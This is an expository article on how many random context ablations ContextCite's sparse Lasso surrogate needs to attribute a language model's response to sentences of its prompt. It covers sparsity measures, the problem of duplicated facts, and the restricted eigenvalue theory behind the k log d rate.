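# How many random context ablations a sparse source-attribution surrogate needs

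## Random ablations, the sparse surrogate and what counts as enough

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a prompt led a language model to its response. The prompt usually holds a question and some text to answer it from, such as an article, a few retrieved web pages or a set of documents. The model may have used two sentences out of a hundred, misread one of them, or answered from what it learned in training, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the response alone. Most methods therefore delete parts of the prompt, because removing a sentence that led to the response should make that response less probable.

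Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this test into a regression. Their method deletes a random half or so of the text many times, records how probable the original response remains each time, and fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to the results. Each deletion requires a pass through the language model, so the practical question is how many deletions the fit needs.

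In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' worked example, the context is the 98-sentence Wikipedia article on the climate of Antarctica, and the question is what the weather is like there in January. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered that the temperature at McMurdo Station ranges from −26 °C to −3 °C and that the Antarctic Peninsula has temperatures around 15 °C. From 32 random deletions, they obtained two large weights, 58.1 and 33.9, for one sentence about the Peninsula and one about McMurdo. A sentence on how dry the continent is got 3.06, and the heading "Ice shelves" got −1.71.

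The answer is partly wrong. The McMurdo sentence gives a mean of −26 °C for August and only −3 °C for January. A search for text that *supports* the answer could well skip that sentence, but ContextCite is designed to find text that *caused* the answer, so it should return the sentence.

### Sources, masks and logits

A source is one removable part of the context, and d is the number of sources. A source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a word; Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences. A mask v is a row of d zeros and ones, where 1 keeps a source and 0 removes it, and a context ablation is one run of the model under one mask. (Notation varies. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, write 1 for a removed piece and n for the number of pieces. Here n is always the number of ablations.)

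A source can be removed from the context in more than one way. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete its text and join up what remains, which can change the meaning of the remainder. If "Charlie lives in New York" is deleted, for example, "he" in the next sentence may refer to somebody else. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces attribution through conversations with AI agents, instead zeroes the attention mask over the source, so the scored text keeps its position in the prompt. The two methods can give different probabilities when the same sources are removed, so a number of ablations that is enough for one may not be enough for the other.

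For each mask, f(v) is the probability that the model would produce the original response, token for token, from the ablated context. The surrogate predicts the logit of that probability,

$$g(v)=\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}.$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the logit because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can fall outside that range. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same transform for the same reason. Suppose, for example, that the response has even odds without sources A and B, and that each source multiplies the odds by ten. Adding one source raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.91, and adding the other raises it to 0.99, so the first appears to contribute 0.41 and the second 0.08. On the logit scale, each source adds 2.3 regardless of order, which a linear model can represent exactly.

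A weight of 58.1 implies that one sentence multiplies the odds of the response by about 10²⁵. A factor this large can arise because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. That product is tiny for any long response, and a modest drop in the probability of each of many tokens adds up to a very large change in the logit.

### From masks to weights

The surrogate has one constant b and one weight for each source:

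$$\hat g(v)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j.$$

ContextCite finds the weights in four steps.

1. Draw n masks at random, keeping each source with probability 1/2 independently of the others. This is the same as drawing uniformly from all 2^d subsets of the sources. In the Antarctic example about 49 of the 98 sentences survive in a typical mask.
2. For each mask, run the model on the ablated context, the question and the original response, and convert the probability of the response to its logit, y.
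3. Fit a Lasso to the n pairs of mask and logit.
4. Take the fitted weights as the attribution scores. The constant plays no further part.

The Lasso is least-squares regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. In the form that scikit-learn uses (the software library with which Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit theirs), it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-b-w\cdot v_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|.$$

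The first term alone is ordinary least squares. The second term pulls every weight towards zero, and because the pull does not fade as a weight gets small, many weights end at exactly zero. A weight stays nonzero only if setting it to zero would raise the squared-error term by more than it would lower the penalty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set the penalty level λ to 0.01 throughout. Later work has largely copied this setup. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* also uses 0.01, as does *Tokengeist*, with 64 ablations and the same keep probability of 1/2.

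The penalty matters most when there are fewer ablations than sources, because infinitely many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly and least squares ranks them all equally. Suppose sources A and B are always kept or removed together in the sampled masks, and the logit is 4 higher when they are kept. The weights (4, 0), (0, 4), (2, 2) and (104, −100) all reproduce the data. The Lasso penalty rules out the last pair, whose absolute values sum to 204, but doesn't distinguish the other three, which all sum to 4. Only another mask that separates A from B can show which of them matters.

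These techniques predate their use on language models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly an extension of LIME, a 2016 method for explaining classifiers' predictions. LIME gives more weight to ablations that stay close to the full input, while ContextCite weights them all equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also cite datamodels, which predict how leaving out parts of a model's *training* data changes its output.

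With unlimited ablations and no penalty, equal weighting would make a source's weight converge to the average logit over all masks that keep the source minus the average over all masks that remove it. This equals the change from removing that source alone from the full context if sources contribute additively, but the two can differ otherwise. For example, when two sentences state the same fact, removing either one from the full context changes nothing, yet both get positive weights from random masks because half of the masks that remove one also remove the other. *AttriBoT* (2024), a paper on computing single-removal effects with less compute, describes ContextCite as a way of approximating them, which is accurate only to the extent that sources contribute additively.

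### What one ablation costs

The response already exists when an ablation is run, so the model can process all its tokens in one forward pass and return the probability of each. The masks do not depend on one another's results, so all n passes can run in parallel. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 ablations take 32 times as much compute as generating the response. This is probably a little too high, since each pass leaves out about half of the context and generation has to produce tokens one at a time.

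The same passes can be used to attribute every part of the response. To attribute one sentence, a user takes its probability given the ablated context, the question and the response so far. Every pass has already produced the necessary token probabilities, so attributing another sentence requires another Lasso fit but no further model calls. Conditioning on the response so far can hide a source. If the response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, and the fit may find no source for it even though the birth year came from the context. Because all sentences share the same masks, n has to be large enough for whichever sentence is hardest to attribute.

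Two simple alternatives are useful comparisons for these numbers. Leave-one-out removes each source alone from the full context and records the change. It needs d ablations plus a pass on the full context, which Liaw and colleagues consider likely to be too many for long prompts. Ordinary least squares has to determine d weights and a constant, so it needs at least d+1 ablations. Even that may not be enough, because random masks may repeat information, and a fit with exactly as many unknowns as data points runs through every point, so it also fits any part of the model's behaviour that is not linear.

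For the Antarctic article, the two reference figures are 98 and 99, and the surrogate used 32 ablations. The saving depends heavily on how many sentences the text has. In the datasets used by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, CNN DailyMail news articles average 32.4 sentences, so 32 ablations save almost nothing over leave-one-out. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset, average 165.8 sentences. The longest has 872, and 32 ablations would be about a 27th of the number leave-one-out needs for it.

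### Enough for what?

Seekr, an AI company that sells attribution as a service, lets its customers set the number of ablations, n, anywhere from 32 to 256, or leave the choice to the software. Whether a given n is enough depends on which of at least three things the customer wants from the weights.

One goal is prediction, where the surrogate should come close to the model's actual logit for a mask that nobody has run. Another is weight estimation, where the weights should be close to the values that unlimited ablations would give, so that one can say, for example, that one sentence mattered twice as much as another. The most demanding is support recovery, which means identifying the support, the exact set of sources with non-zero weight. A claim that a response did not depend on some document is a claim about the support.

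The goals come apart easily. Take four sources whose contributions to the logit are exactly additive, and a fit that gets them slightly wrong:

| Source | True weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the constant is right on average, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the predictions over all 16 masks is 0.19, while the logit varies with a standard deviation of 3.4. The predictions are therefore excellent, but the fit recovers the wrong support, because it drops source 3, which matters a little, and includes source 4, which has no effect.

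Prediction and weight estimation are more closely related to each other than either is to support recovery. When masks keep each source half the time, the mean squared prediction error equals a quarter of the sum of the squared weight errors, plus any error that no linear surrogate could avoid. In this example, the mean squared prediction error is 0.15/4, whose square root is the 0.19 above. A fit that predicts logits well under these masks therefore has a small total squared weight error. Individual weights can still be inaccurate relative to their size, as with source 3, which the fit misses entirely. The equation also doesn't cover other kinds of mask, such as those that remove a single sentence.

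In practice most evaluations do not measure any of the three goals directly. They use one of two scores.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) comes from *TRAK* (2023), a paper on attributing predictions to training data. For contexts, the evaluator draws fresh random masks, sums the scores of the sources each mask keeps, and computes the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. A score of 1 means that the attribution ranks the ablations in exactly the right order. In the original setting, each subset requires training a new model, and the definition in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) averages over the randomness in training. Scoring a fixed response under a fixed mask has no such randomness, so one pass per mask is enough.

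LDS depends only on order, so ranking probabilities gives the same score as ranking logits. For the same reason, LDS cannot detect weights of the wrong size, and halving every weight in a perfect surrogate would leave the score at 1. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that a rank correlation does not measure whether predicted changes have the correct magnitude. This matters particularly for the Lasso, whose penalty shrinks weights by design. A high LDS is evidence that the surrogate ranks ablations well, but on its own it is little evidence that the weights are correct.

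The other score is the top-k log-probability drop. The evaluator removes the k sources with the highest scores and records how far the log-probability of the response falls:

$$\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{full context})-\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{context without the top } k).$$

A larger score is better. The evaluator chooses this k (Cohen-Wang and colleagues use 1, 3 and 5), which is separate from the sparsity k, the number of sources that really matter. For k = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out, because it tries removing each source on its own. The score does not depend on the order of the sources within the top k, or on anything ranked below them.

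The faulty fit in the table does well on both scores. Its LDS over all 16 masks is 0.95, its top-1 and top-2 drops are the largest possible, and its top-3 drop in the logit is 0.3 below the maximum of 9.3. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that 32 ablations did well on LDS and top-k drop, but this result concerns ranking ablations and finding the strongest sources. It doesn't show whether 32 ablations recover the support. It is also separate from the theoretical argument they cite, that the number of ablations needed should grow as k log d.

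A user can check a single fit by holding out a few ablations and computing the LDS on them, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend. This takes a few extra passes and tests prediction. Testing support recovery would generally take far more ablations than the method is meant to save, because the user would first have to establish the true list of sources.

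## How many sources matter to a response

The claim that a few dozen ablations are enough assumes that k, the number of sources that matter, is small. There are at least three ways to count k, and they can give very different values for the same weights.

Exact sparsity is the number of weights that are not zero. Thresholded sparsity is the number of weights, or measured effects, larger than some chosen size. Effective sparsity has no cut-off and compares the sum of the absolute weights with the sum of their squares:

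$$s(w)=\frac{\bigl(\sum_j |w_j|\bigr)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

If m sources have equal nonzero weights and the others have zero weight, this ratio is exactly m. If one weight is much larger than all the others combined, it is close to 1.

Suppose a context has 98 sources, as the Antarctic article does, with weights of 4, 3 and 0.1 for each of the other 96. The exact sparsity is 98. The thresholded sparsity is 2 for any threshold between 0.1 and 3. The absolute weights sum to 16.6 and their squares sum to 25.96, so the effective sparsity is 16.6²/25.96, or about 10.6.

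Lopes (2012), in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, proposed this ratio for recovering sparse signals from few measurements. He argues that the exact count is unstable because changing a zero to 0.0001 raises it by one, whereas the ratio barely changes. The ratio also never exceeds the exact count. Language models have the same problem, since deleting almost any sentence slightly shifts the probability of the response, so the exact sparsity of a real context is probably close to d. *Sparse Recovery* (2024) also uses effective sparsity because it is robust to small perturbations.

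The ratio still involves a choice about how much small weights should count. *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2015) makes that choice explicit with a family of measures. If p_j is source j's share of the total absolute weight, the family is

$$s_q(w)=\Bigl(\sum_j p_j^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

For the 98 weights above, it equals 98 at q = 0, about 37 as q approaches 1, 10.6 at q = 2 (the ratio above), and 4.2 as q approaches infinity.

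Which count to use depends on the goal. For support recovery, the exact count matters, and if it is 98 out of 98, sparsity does not reduce the number of ablations required. For prediction, the large weights are enough. A surrogate that keeps the weights of 4 and 3, drops the rest and adjusts its constant has a typical error of 0.49 under random half masks, compared with a standard deviation of 2.55 in the logit. Effective sparsity suits weight estimation when there is no natural cut-off, because it includes the small weights, which make up 9.6 of the 16.6 that the Lasso penalises. However, it does not identify particular sources, and no group of ten or eleven stands out in this example.

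### The count behind ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues treated each sentence of a response as one statement, and called a source relevant to a statement if removing that source alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least 2. They tested every source for every statement in Llama-3-8B's responses to 1,000 random examples from each of two datasets. In CNN DailyMail, the model summarises a news article, and in Natural Questions, it uses a Wikipedia article to answer a Google search query.

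They plot the number of relevant sources beside the total and describe it as "often small", but don't give a mean or a median. The contrast is greatest for Natural Questions, whose articles average 103.3 sentences and run up to 353. This is decent evidence that k is usually far below d, but it doesn't give users a value of k to put into k log d.

The choice of examples probably favours small counts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the Natural Questions examples that the article alone could answer, and a question with a short factual answer often depends on one passage. They also counted sources separately for each statement. Each sentence of a three-sentence summary may draw on different parts of the article, so k can be larger for the whole summary.

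The weights in the paper's randomly chosen examples, again with Llama-3-8B, vary considerably. For a question about a musician who had worked with King Crimson, the four largest weights are 1.82, 1.79, 1.71 and 1.46, so no single source dominates. For one sentence of a news summary, they are 34.3, 19.1, 18.4 and 10.8. For a question about which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented, the largest weight is 0.0391, which changes the odds by 4%. The model presumably learned the answer in training, so k is zero for most purposes.

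### What a factor of 2 leaves out

A factor of 2 is a change of 0.69 in the log-probability. If we read the 98 weights above as changes in log-probability, the sources at 4 and 3 are well above 0.69, while each source at 0.1 is below it and changes the probability by only about 10%. But removing all 96 of these small sources together would cut the probability by a factor of about 15,000, compared with about 1,100 for removing the two large ones.

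Each random mask removes about half of the sources with small effects, so their combined effect is similar from mask to mask, and the surrogate's constant term absorbs most of it. These sources matter more to a claim that the response depends on two sources than to the surrogate.

The threshold also requires a smaller drop per token for long statements than for short ones. A 30-token sentence crosses it if the probability of each token falls by 2.3%, while a one-token answer has to lose half its probability. Summary sentences may therefore have more relevant sources than short answers simply because they are longer. The threshold does not correspond to a fixed weight in the surrogate either, because a fall from 0.98 to 0.49 changes the logit by 3.9, while a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 changes it by 0.7.

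One way to test whether the many weak sources matter is to delete them all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did roughly this with Natural Questions. They kept only the highest-scoring 8 to 128 sentences of each article and had Llama-3-8B answer again. Its average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was higher than with the whole article. Eight sentences are less than a tenth of an average article, so much of the text seems to have been unnecessary for answering. But F1 measures the quality of the new answer, and the probability of the original response may still have depended on the deleted text.

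*AttriBoT* removes each source alone and applies a statistical test for outliers instead of a fixed factor, so a source is highly contributive if its score is far from the others in the same context. That works well for the 98 weights above, but it would fail if forty sources contributed 1 each and the rest nothing, because none of the forty would be an outlier. A count of outliers is small almost by design, so it is weak evidence about k, though it suits *AttriBoT*'s purpose of checking whether methods that need less compute find the top sources. *AttriBoT* does say, based on earlier work, that attributions "tend to be sparse" in summarisation and question answering.

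### Facts stated in more than one place

A more basic problem with single removals is that when two sentences state the same fact, neither counts as relevant. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found that leave-one-out underestimates duplicated supporting sentences so badly that its selection of sentences becomes close to random. *CUE-R* (2026), a study of retrieved evidence, found that removing two supporting items together did far more damage than removing either one alone.

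*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in real documents. For questions about long PDFs from the benchmark MMLongBench-Doc, it checked whether the required facts also appeared outside the annotated location. In the test sample, 19.5% of 154 questions had at least one such copy. When that sample was combined with an earlier development sample, the share was 54% for financial reports, which repeat the same figures in several statements, and 4% for tutorial slides. The true rates may be higher, because Claude made the audit's annotations, and two human reviewers found copies for 2 of 15 questions that it had marked as having none.

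Yuan and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and for which the input contained more than one copy of the relevant fact. They masked either the fact's annotated location or all of its known locations.

| Model | Answers tested | Survive masking of annotated location | Survive masking of all known locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
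| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

The gap between the last two columns is 41 to 56 percentage points. In those cases the answer depended on the fact, but a single removal would have suggested otherwise. When the fact appeared only once, 11% to 33% of answers stayed correct after it was removed, so single removals work much better without copies. The samples are small, and an answer can stay correct while its probability halves, so these percentages do not convert directly into errors in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' count.

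Random masks do detect copies, but they spread the credit. Suppose a fact adds A to the logit as long as at least one of its r copies survives. Removing one copy then matters only in masks that have also removed the other r − 1, so with unlimited ablations and no penalty each copy gets a weight of

$$\frac{A}{2^{\,r-1}}.$$

With A = 4, the surrogate gives a single copy a weight of 4, two copies 2 each and four copies 0.5 each. Repetition therefore makes the problem harder, because there are more sources to find and each has a weaker signal. Removing one source at a time would reveal one relevant source when there is a single copy and none when there are two or four.

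Removing sources one at a time can also overstate their effects. If a response needs two facts together, removing either one loses the full effect, so single removals credit each fact with all of it, while random masks credit each with half. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions meant to need facts from several documents, *AttriBoT* found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the sum of the effects of removing its sentences singly. That suggests neither problem is severe within HotpotQA paragraphs, although a correlation would not reveal a constant factor between the two quantities, and this comparison would not detect copies in different paragraphs.

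### Concentration in other kinds of text

Question answering may be an unusually favourable case, because the question singles out a small part of the text. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, studied ordinary text continuation. He took 30-token passages from the middle of documents such as novels and TED talks, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and recorded how much worse a language model predicted the passage.

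About 90% of sentences within the last 32 tokens helped, falling to 55–60% of those more than 500 tokens back. By the exact count, most of the text therefore matters, although the figure for distant sentences is weak evidence because a sentence with no real effect would seem to help about half the time. Influence was concentrated in far fewer sentences. The five strongest held 30–51% of the total positive influence, compared with 44% in the example of 98 weights. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all sentences have equal influence and near 1 when one has nearly all of it, was between 0.78 and 0.90. Barenholtz attributes this concentration to recency, because sentences at the same distance from the passage had similar influence wherever they stood in the document, except that the opening sentences of fiction had slightly more.

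*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested four models that reason in writing before they answer. For each part of the output, it measured the entropy of the attribution scores divided by the maximum possible entropy, so a value of 1 means that every source has the same score. DS-Qwen3-8B generally had the most diffuse attributions, followed by Qwen3-8B. The entropy mostly rose or stayed level during the reasoning, then fell sharply at the end, so k can change within a single output.

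Converting a normalised entropy to k requires d. The exponential of the entropy, which is the q = 1 member of the earlier family, equals d raised to the power of the normalised entropy. A normalised entropy of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 10 equal sources out of 100, but 20 out of 400.

At the other extreme, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short news items and a question that only the seventh could answer. As expected, removing the seventh item lowered the log-probability of the response the most. Such a test has k near 1 by construction, so it is a poor guide to summaries. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' count still seems the most direct evidence for those. Splitting sentences into words probably increases k further.

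### Choosing n without knowing k

A user has to choose the number of ablations before learning how many sources matter. The estimate k log d is much more sensitive to an error in k than to a change in d. Going from the 98-sentence Antarctic article to the 872-sentence article in TyDi QA raises log d by 48%. Using the effective sparsity of 10.6 instead of the thresholded sparsity of 2 multiplies the estimate by five, and using the exact sparsity multiplies it by 49.

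Measuring k directly, by removing each source alone, defeats the purpose, because the user then has the leave-one-out scores anyway.

Counting the non-zero weights after the fit doesn't reliably measure how many sources matter, because the count also depends on λ and n. *SelfCite* (2025) notes that a higher penalty level sets more weights to zero. In one dataset that *Tokengeist* uses, conversations have a median of 77 sentences and the fit has 64 ablations. *Tokengeist* notes that such a fit is underdetermined and returns a small set of non-zero weights. The fit would do so even if all 77 sentences mattered.

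Lopes shows how to estimate effective sparsity without first recovering the weights. His method uses a small number of random linear measurements and does not assume that the signal is sparse. The width of its confidence interval does not depend on the number of entries in the signal. Applying the method to context ablations would take further work, because masks can only keep or remove a source and the logit is not exactly linear in them.

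Another option is a method in which the number of model calls does not depend on k. Liaw and colleagues estimate the leave-one-out effects by assuming that the model's response is stable, which roughly means that the higher-order terms in its dependence on the sources shrink quickly. Their bound on this number depends on the error the user will tolerate, and the user has to guess whether the response is stable instead of guessing k.

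## Why fewer ablations than sources can suffice

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain in a short appendix why ContextCite can work with fewer ablations than sources. They point out that the user controls the masks, and that choosing them by independent coin flips makes the regression "well-behaved". Two theorems in Martin Wainwright's textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2019) then imply that a constant multiple of k log d ablations is enough, where the constant does not depend on k or d.

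The argument has five premises, some of which the appendix leaves implicit:

1. Linearity: the logit is a constant plus one weight for each source kept, plus an error term.
2. Sparsity: only k of the d weights are non-zero.
3. Random masks: every entry of every mask is an independent fair coin flip.
4. Well-behaved noise: the error term averages to zero, has a limited spread σ, and is unrelated to which sources the mask keeps.
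5. A suitable penalty: the penalty level λ matches the size of the noise.

ContextCite samples its masks at random, and the user can adjust the penalty. Sparsity depends on the text and the task. Linearity and well-behaved noise are mathematical assumptions about the language model that no choice of masks can guarantee.

### How random masks separate the sources

The argument is easier to follow if a mask entry is +1 for a source that stays and −1 for one that goes, instead of 1 and 0. Writing x = 2v − 1 and β = w/2, the surrogate becomes

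$$y_i=b'+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j x_{ij}+\varepsilon_i,\qquad b'=b+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j .$$

This changes nothing of substance. Each coefficient is half the old weight, the constant absorbs the difference, and the Lasso gives the same fit if λ doubles. But each source's column of n entries now averages to about zero, so the correlation between two columns is simply the average of their products:

$$r_{jl}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_{ij}x_{il}.$$

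Each product is +1 if the mask keeps or removes both sources and −1 if it keeps only one, with equal probability. The correlation over n masks is therefore an average of n fair coin flips, and its typical size is 1/√n, or about 0.18 for 32 masks.

Now take the crudest possible estimate of a source's coefficient: subtract the constant from each logit, multiply by +1 or −1 according to whether the source was present, and average. The result is

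$$\frac1n\sum_i x_{ij}(y_i-b')=\beta_j+\sum_{l\neq j}r_{jl}\beta_l+\frac1n\sum_i x_{ij}\varepsilon_i .$$

The first term is the coefficient we want, the last is averaged noise, and the middle one is leakage from other sources that happened to be kept or removed in many of the same masks. Suppose three sources out of 98 have coefficients of 1 and the others have 0. With 32 masks, the leakage into an irrelevant source is the sum of three small correlations, with a typical size of √(3/32), or 0.31. The estimates for the relevant sources are about 1, give or take 0.25. Most of the irrelevant sources can already be distinguished from the relevant ones, even though 32 equations cannot determine 98 unknowns.

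There are 95 irrelevant sources, though, and one of them may be unlucky. The chance that an average of n fair coin flips exceeds t is at most e^(−nt²/2). Among d such averages, the expected number above t is therefore at most d·e^(−nt²/2), which falls to one at

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln d}{n}} .$$

The logarithm arises because large chance correlations are so rare that having many more sources raises the largest one only slightly. With 32 masks, t is 0.54 for 98 sources and 0.65 for 872. Lowering it to 0.54 for the longer text takes 47 masks, although that text has nine times as many sources. The formula gives slightly high values at this scale. An exact binomial calculation gives a 49% chance that at least one of the other 97 sources has a correlation of 0.5 or more in magnitude with a given source.

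The same reasoning applied to leakage gives a first estimate of n. If k sources have equal coefficients, their combined leakage is typically √(k/n) times one coefficient, and the worst case among d sources is about √(2k ln d/n) times. This stays below the coefficient when n is larger than 2k ln d, or about 28 in the example. The required n grows in proportion to k because each relevant source adds leakage to all the other estimates, but only logarithmically with d because an extra irrelevant source just adds one more estimate where the leakage could be large.

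The estimate depends on the leaked amounts having random signs, so that they partly cancel. If all k correlations instead had the maximum size and the same sign, the leakage would be k times the maximum correlation, and n would have to exceed 2k² ln d. That bound is 83 for k = 3 and 917 for k = 10, which is far worse than removing each source once. *A primer on high-dimensional statistics* (Wainwright, 2015), a set of lecture slides, gives both rates for random matrices. Guarantees based on the largest correlation between any pair of columns need order k² log d rows, while those based on how groups of columns behave need only order k log(d/k). A proof of the k log d claim therefore has to consider groups of columns.

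### The restricted eigenvalue condition

Let X be the table of masks, with one row per ablation, and let Δ be a change to the coefficients. When n is less than d, some non-zero Δ always satisfies XΔ = 0. This change cannot be detected from the sample because it alters none of the predictions on the sampled masks.

Weight changes that don't affect the surrogate's fit are dangerous when they involve few sources, such as moving weight between two sources that are always kept or removed together. With n random masks, the columns for a given pair of sources are identical or exactly opposite with probability 1/2^(n−1). Since 98 sources form 4,753 pairs, we expect about two such pairs with 12 masks. With 32 masks, the chance of even one is about two in a million. Many changes still leave the fit unaffected with 32 masks, but they spread over many sources and generally increase the Lasso penalty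 substantially.

The restricted eigenvalue condition makes this precise. Let S be the set of k relevant sources. The condition holds with constant γ > 0 if

$$\frac1n\lVert X\Delta\rVert_2^2\;\ge\;\gamma\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2
\quad\text{for every }\Delta\text{ with}\quad
\sum_{j\notin S}|\Delta_j|\;\le\;3\sum_{j\in S}|\Delta_j| .$$

The left side is the mean squared change in the predictions on the sampled masks, and ‖Δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients. The condition therefore requires any error concentrated mainly on the relevant sources to change the predictions on those masks. Without the restriction on Δ, the largest possible γ would be the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, which is zero whenever there are fewer masks than sources. The restriction allows γ to be positive even then. γ cannot exceed 1, because changing a single coefficient makes the left side exactly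 equal to ‖Δ‖₂².

Wainwright also gives a bound that shows how many random rows this takes. For fair coin-flip masks, and with simplified logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac1n\lVert X\Delta\rVert_2^2\;\ge\;c_1\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2-c_2\,\frac{\ln d}{n}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_1^2,$$

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants and ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. A Δ that satisfies the restriction has ‖Δ‖₁ no larger than 4√k‖Δ‖₂. Substituting this gives γ of at least c₁ − 16c₂k ln d/n, which is positive once n exceeds some multiple of k ln d. Below that, the bound gives no assurance that the masks can tell sparse explanations apart, even if the model is perfectly linear and there is no noise at all.

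Suppose a user varied the share of sources kept from one mask to the next, so that every pair of columns had a correlation of 0.5. Guarantees based on pairwise correlations would then fail, and so would the restricted isometry property, which requires every small group of columns to be nearly uncorrelated. The less strict restricted eigenvalue condition can still hold, as Wainwright shows, with the first term of the bound about half as large.

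### From the condition to the error in the weights

The usual proof uses the condition to bound the error in four steps. Let β̂ be the Lasso's coefficients and Δ = β̂ − β their error. We ignore the constant.

1. The Lasso minimises its objective, so β̂ scores at least as well on it as the true β. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert X\Delta\rVert_2^2\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,(X\Delta)_i+\lambda\bigl(\lVert\beta\rVert_1-\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1\bigr).$$

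2. The noise term is at most ‖Δ‖₁ times the largest average of noise against any one column. Each of these averages has a typical size of σ/√n, and the largest of d is about σ√(2 ln d/n), for the same reason as before.

3. Set λ to twice that largest value. The inequality then becomes

$$\frac1n\lVert X\Delta\rVert_2^2\;\le\;3\lambda\sum_{j\in S}|\Delta_j|-\lambda\sum_{j\notin S}|\Delta_j| .$$

The left side cannot be negative, so the error on irrelevant sources is at most three times the error on relevant ones. This is the restriction in the condition above.

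4. The condition now applies to Δ. The sum over the k relevant sources is at most √k‖Δ‖₂, so γ‖Δ‖₂² ≤ 3λ√k‖Δ‖₂, and dividing through gives

$$\lVert\hat\beta-\beta\rVert_2\;\le\;\frac{3\lambda\sqrt k}{\gamma}\;\approx\;\frac{8.5\,\sigma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{k\ln d}{n}} .$$

Wainwright takes the same approach for a version of the Lasso that caps the sum of the absolute weights rather than penalising it, and gets a factor of 6.9 instead of 8.5.

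The masks need a multiple of k ln d rows for γ to be positive. After that, the error shrinks in proportion to √(k ln d/n), so halving it takes four times as many ablations. The number of ablations needed therefore also depends on σ and on the accuracy the user wants, both of which "order k log d" omits.

The bound is loose for small samples. With two relevant sources out of 98, 32 ablations and the best possible γ of 1, it allows a total error of 4.5σ. If we knew which two sources mattered, ordinary least squares on those two would have a typical error of about σ√(2/32), or 0.25σ. Some of this eighteenfold difference comes from not knowing which sources matter, but much of it comes from looseness in the proof.

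*Restricted Eigenvalue Properties for Correlated Gaussian Designs* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2010) describes a squared error of order k log d/n as minimax optimal, which means that no method has a better worst case except by a constant factor. In related work on minimax rates, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu find that methods like the Lasso reach this rate but need slightly stronger assumptions about the design than a search over every possible set of k sources. For three sources out of 98, there are 152,096 such sets, so a computer could try them all on the same ablations, but the search soon becomes impractical for larger k.

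### What the two cited theorems cover

Theorem 7.16 in Wainwright's textbook gives the bound on ‖XΔ‖², but it assumes that the rows of X are independent Gaussian vectors. The entries of ContextCite's masks take only two values, so they are not Gaussian and the theorem as stated does not apply.

Theorem 7.20 has no such restriction and applies to any fixed design, provided λ is at least twice the largest noise average from step 2. If the weights are k-sparse and the restricted eigenvalue condition holds, the mean squared prediction error is at most 9kλ²/γ, which is of order σ²k ln d/(γn). Without the eigenvalue condition, the theorem gives a weaker bound proportional to λ times the total absolute weight, so the bound falls only as 1/√n.

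Theorem 7.20 bounds prediction error only on the masks already in the sample, with the noise removed. It does not bound the weight errors directly, though the four-step proof does so under the same assumptions. It also does not establish support recovery, for which Wainwright requires a further condition that limits how closely combinations of relevant columns can approximate an irrelevant one. The two theorems that Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite therefore give no assurance that a response did *not* depend on a particular document.

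The Gaussian restriction is easier to remove. Rudelson and Zhou (2011), in *Reconstruction from anisotropic random measurements*, note that the existing proof relied on Gordon's minimax lemma, which has no equivalent for non-Gaussian distributions. They give a different proof for rows with sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve. Their examples include random corners of a cube, which covers random masks of −1 and +1. They also list earlier proofs of the restricted isometry property for random ±1 matrices, including one by Baraniuk and others from 2008. The k log d rate for coin-flip masks is therefore well established, though by these results rather than by the theorem in the appendix.

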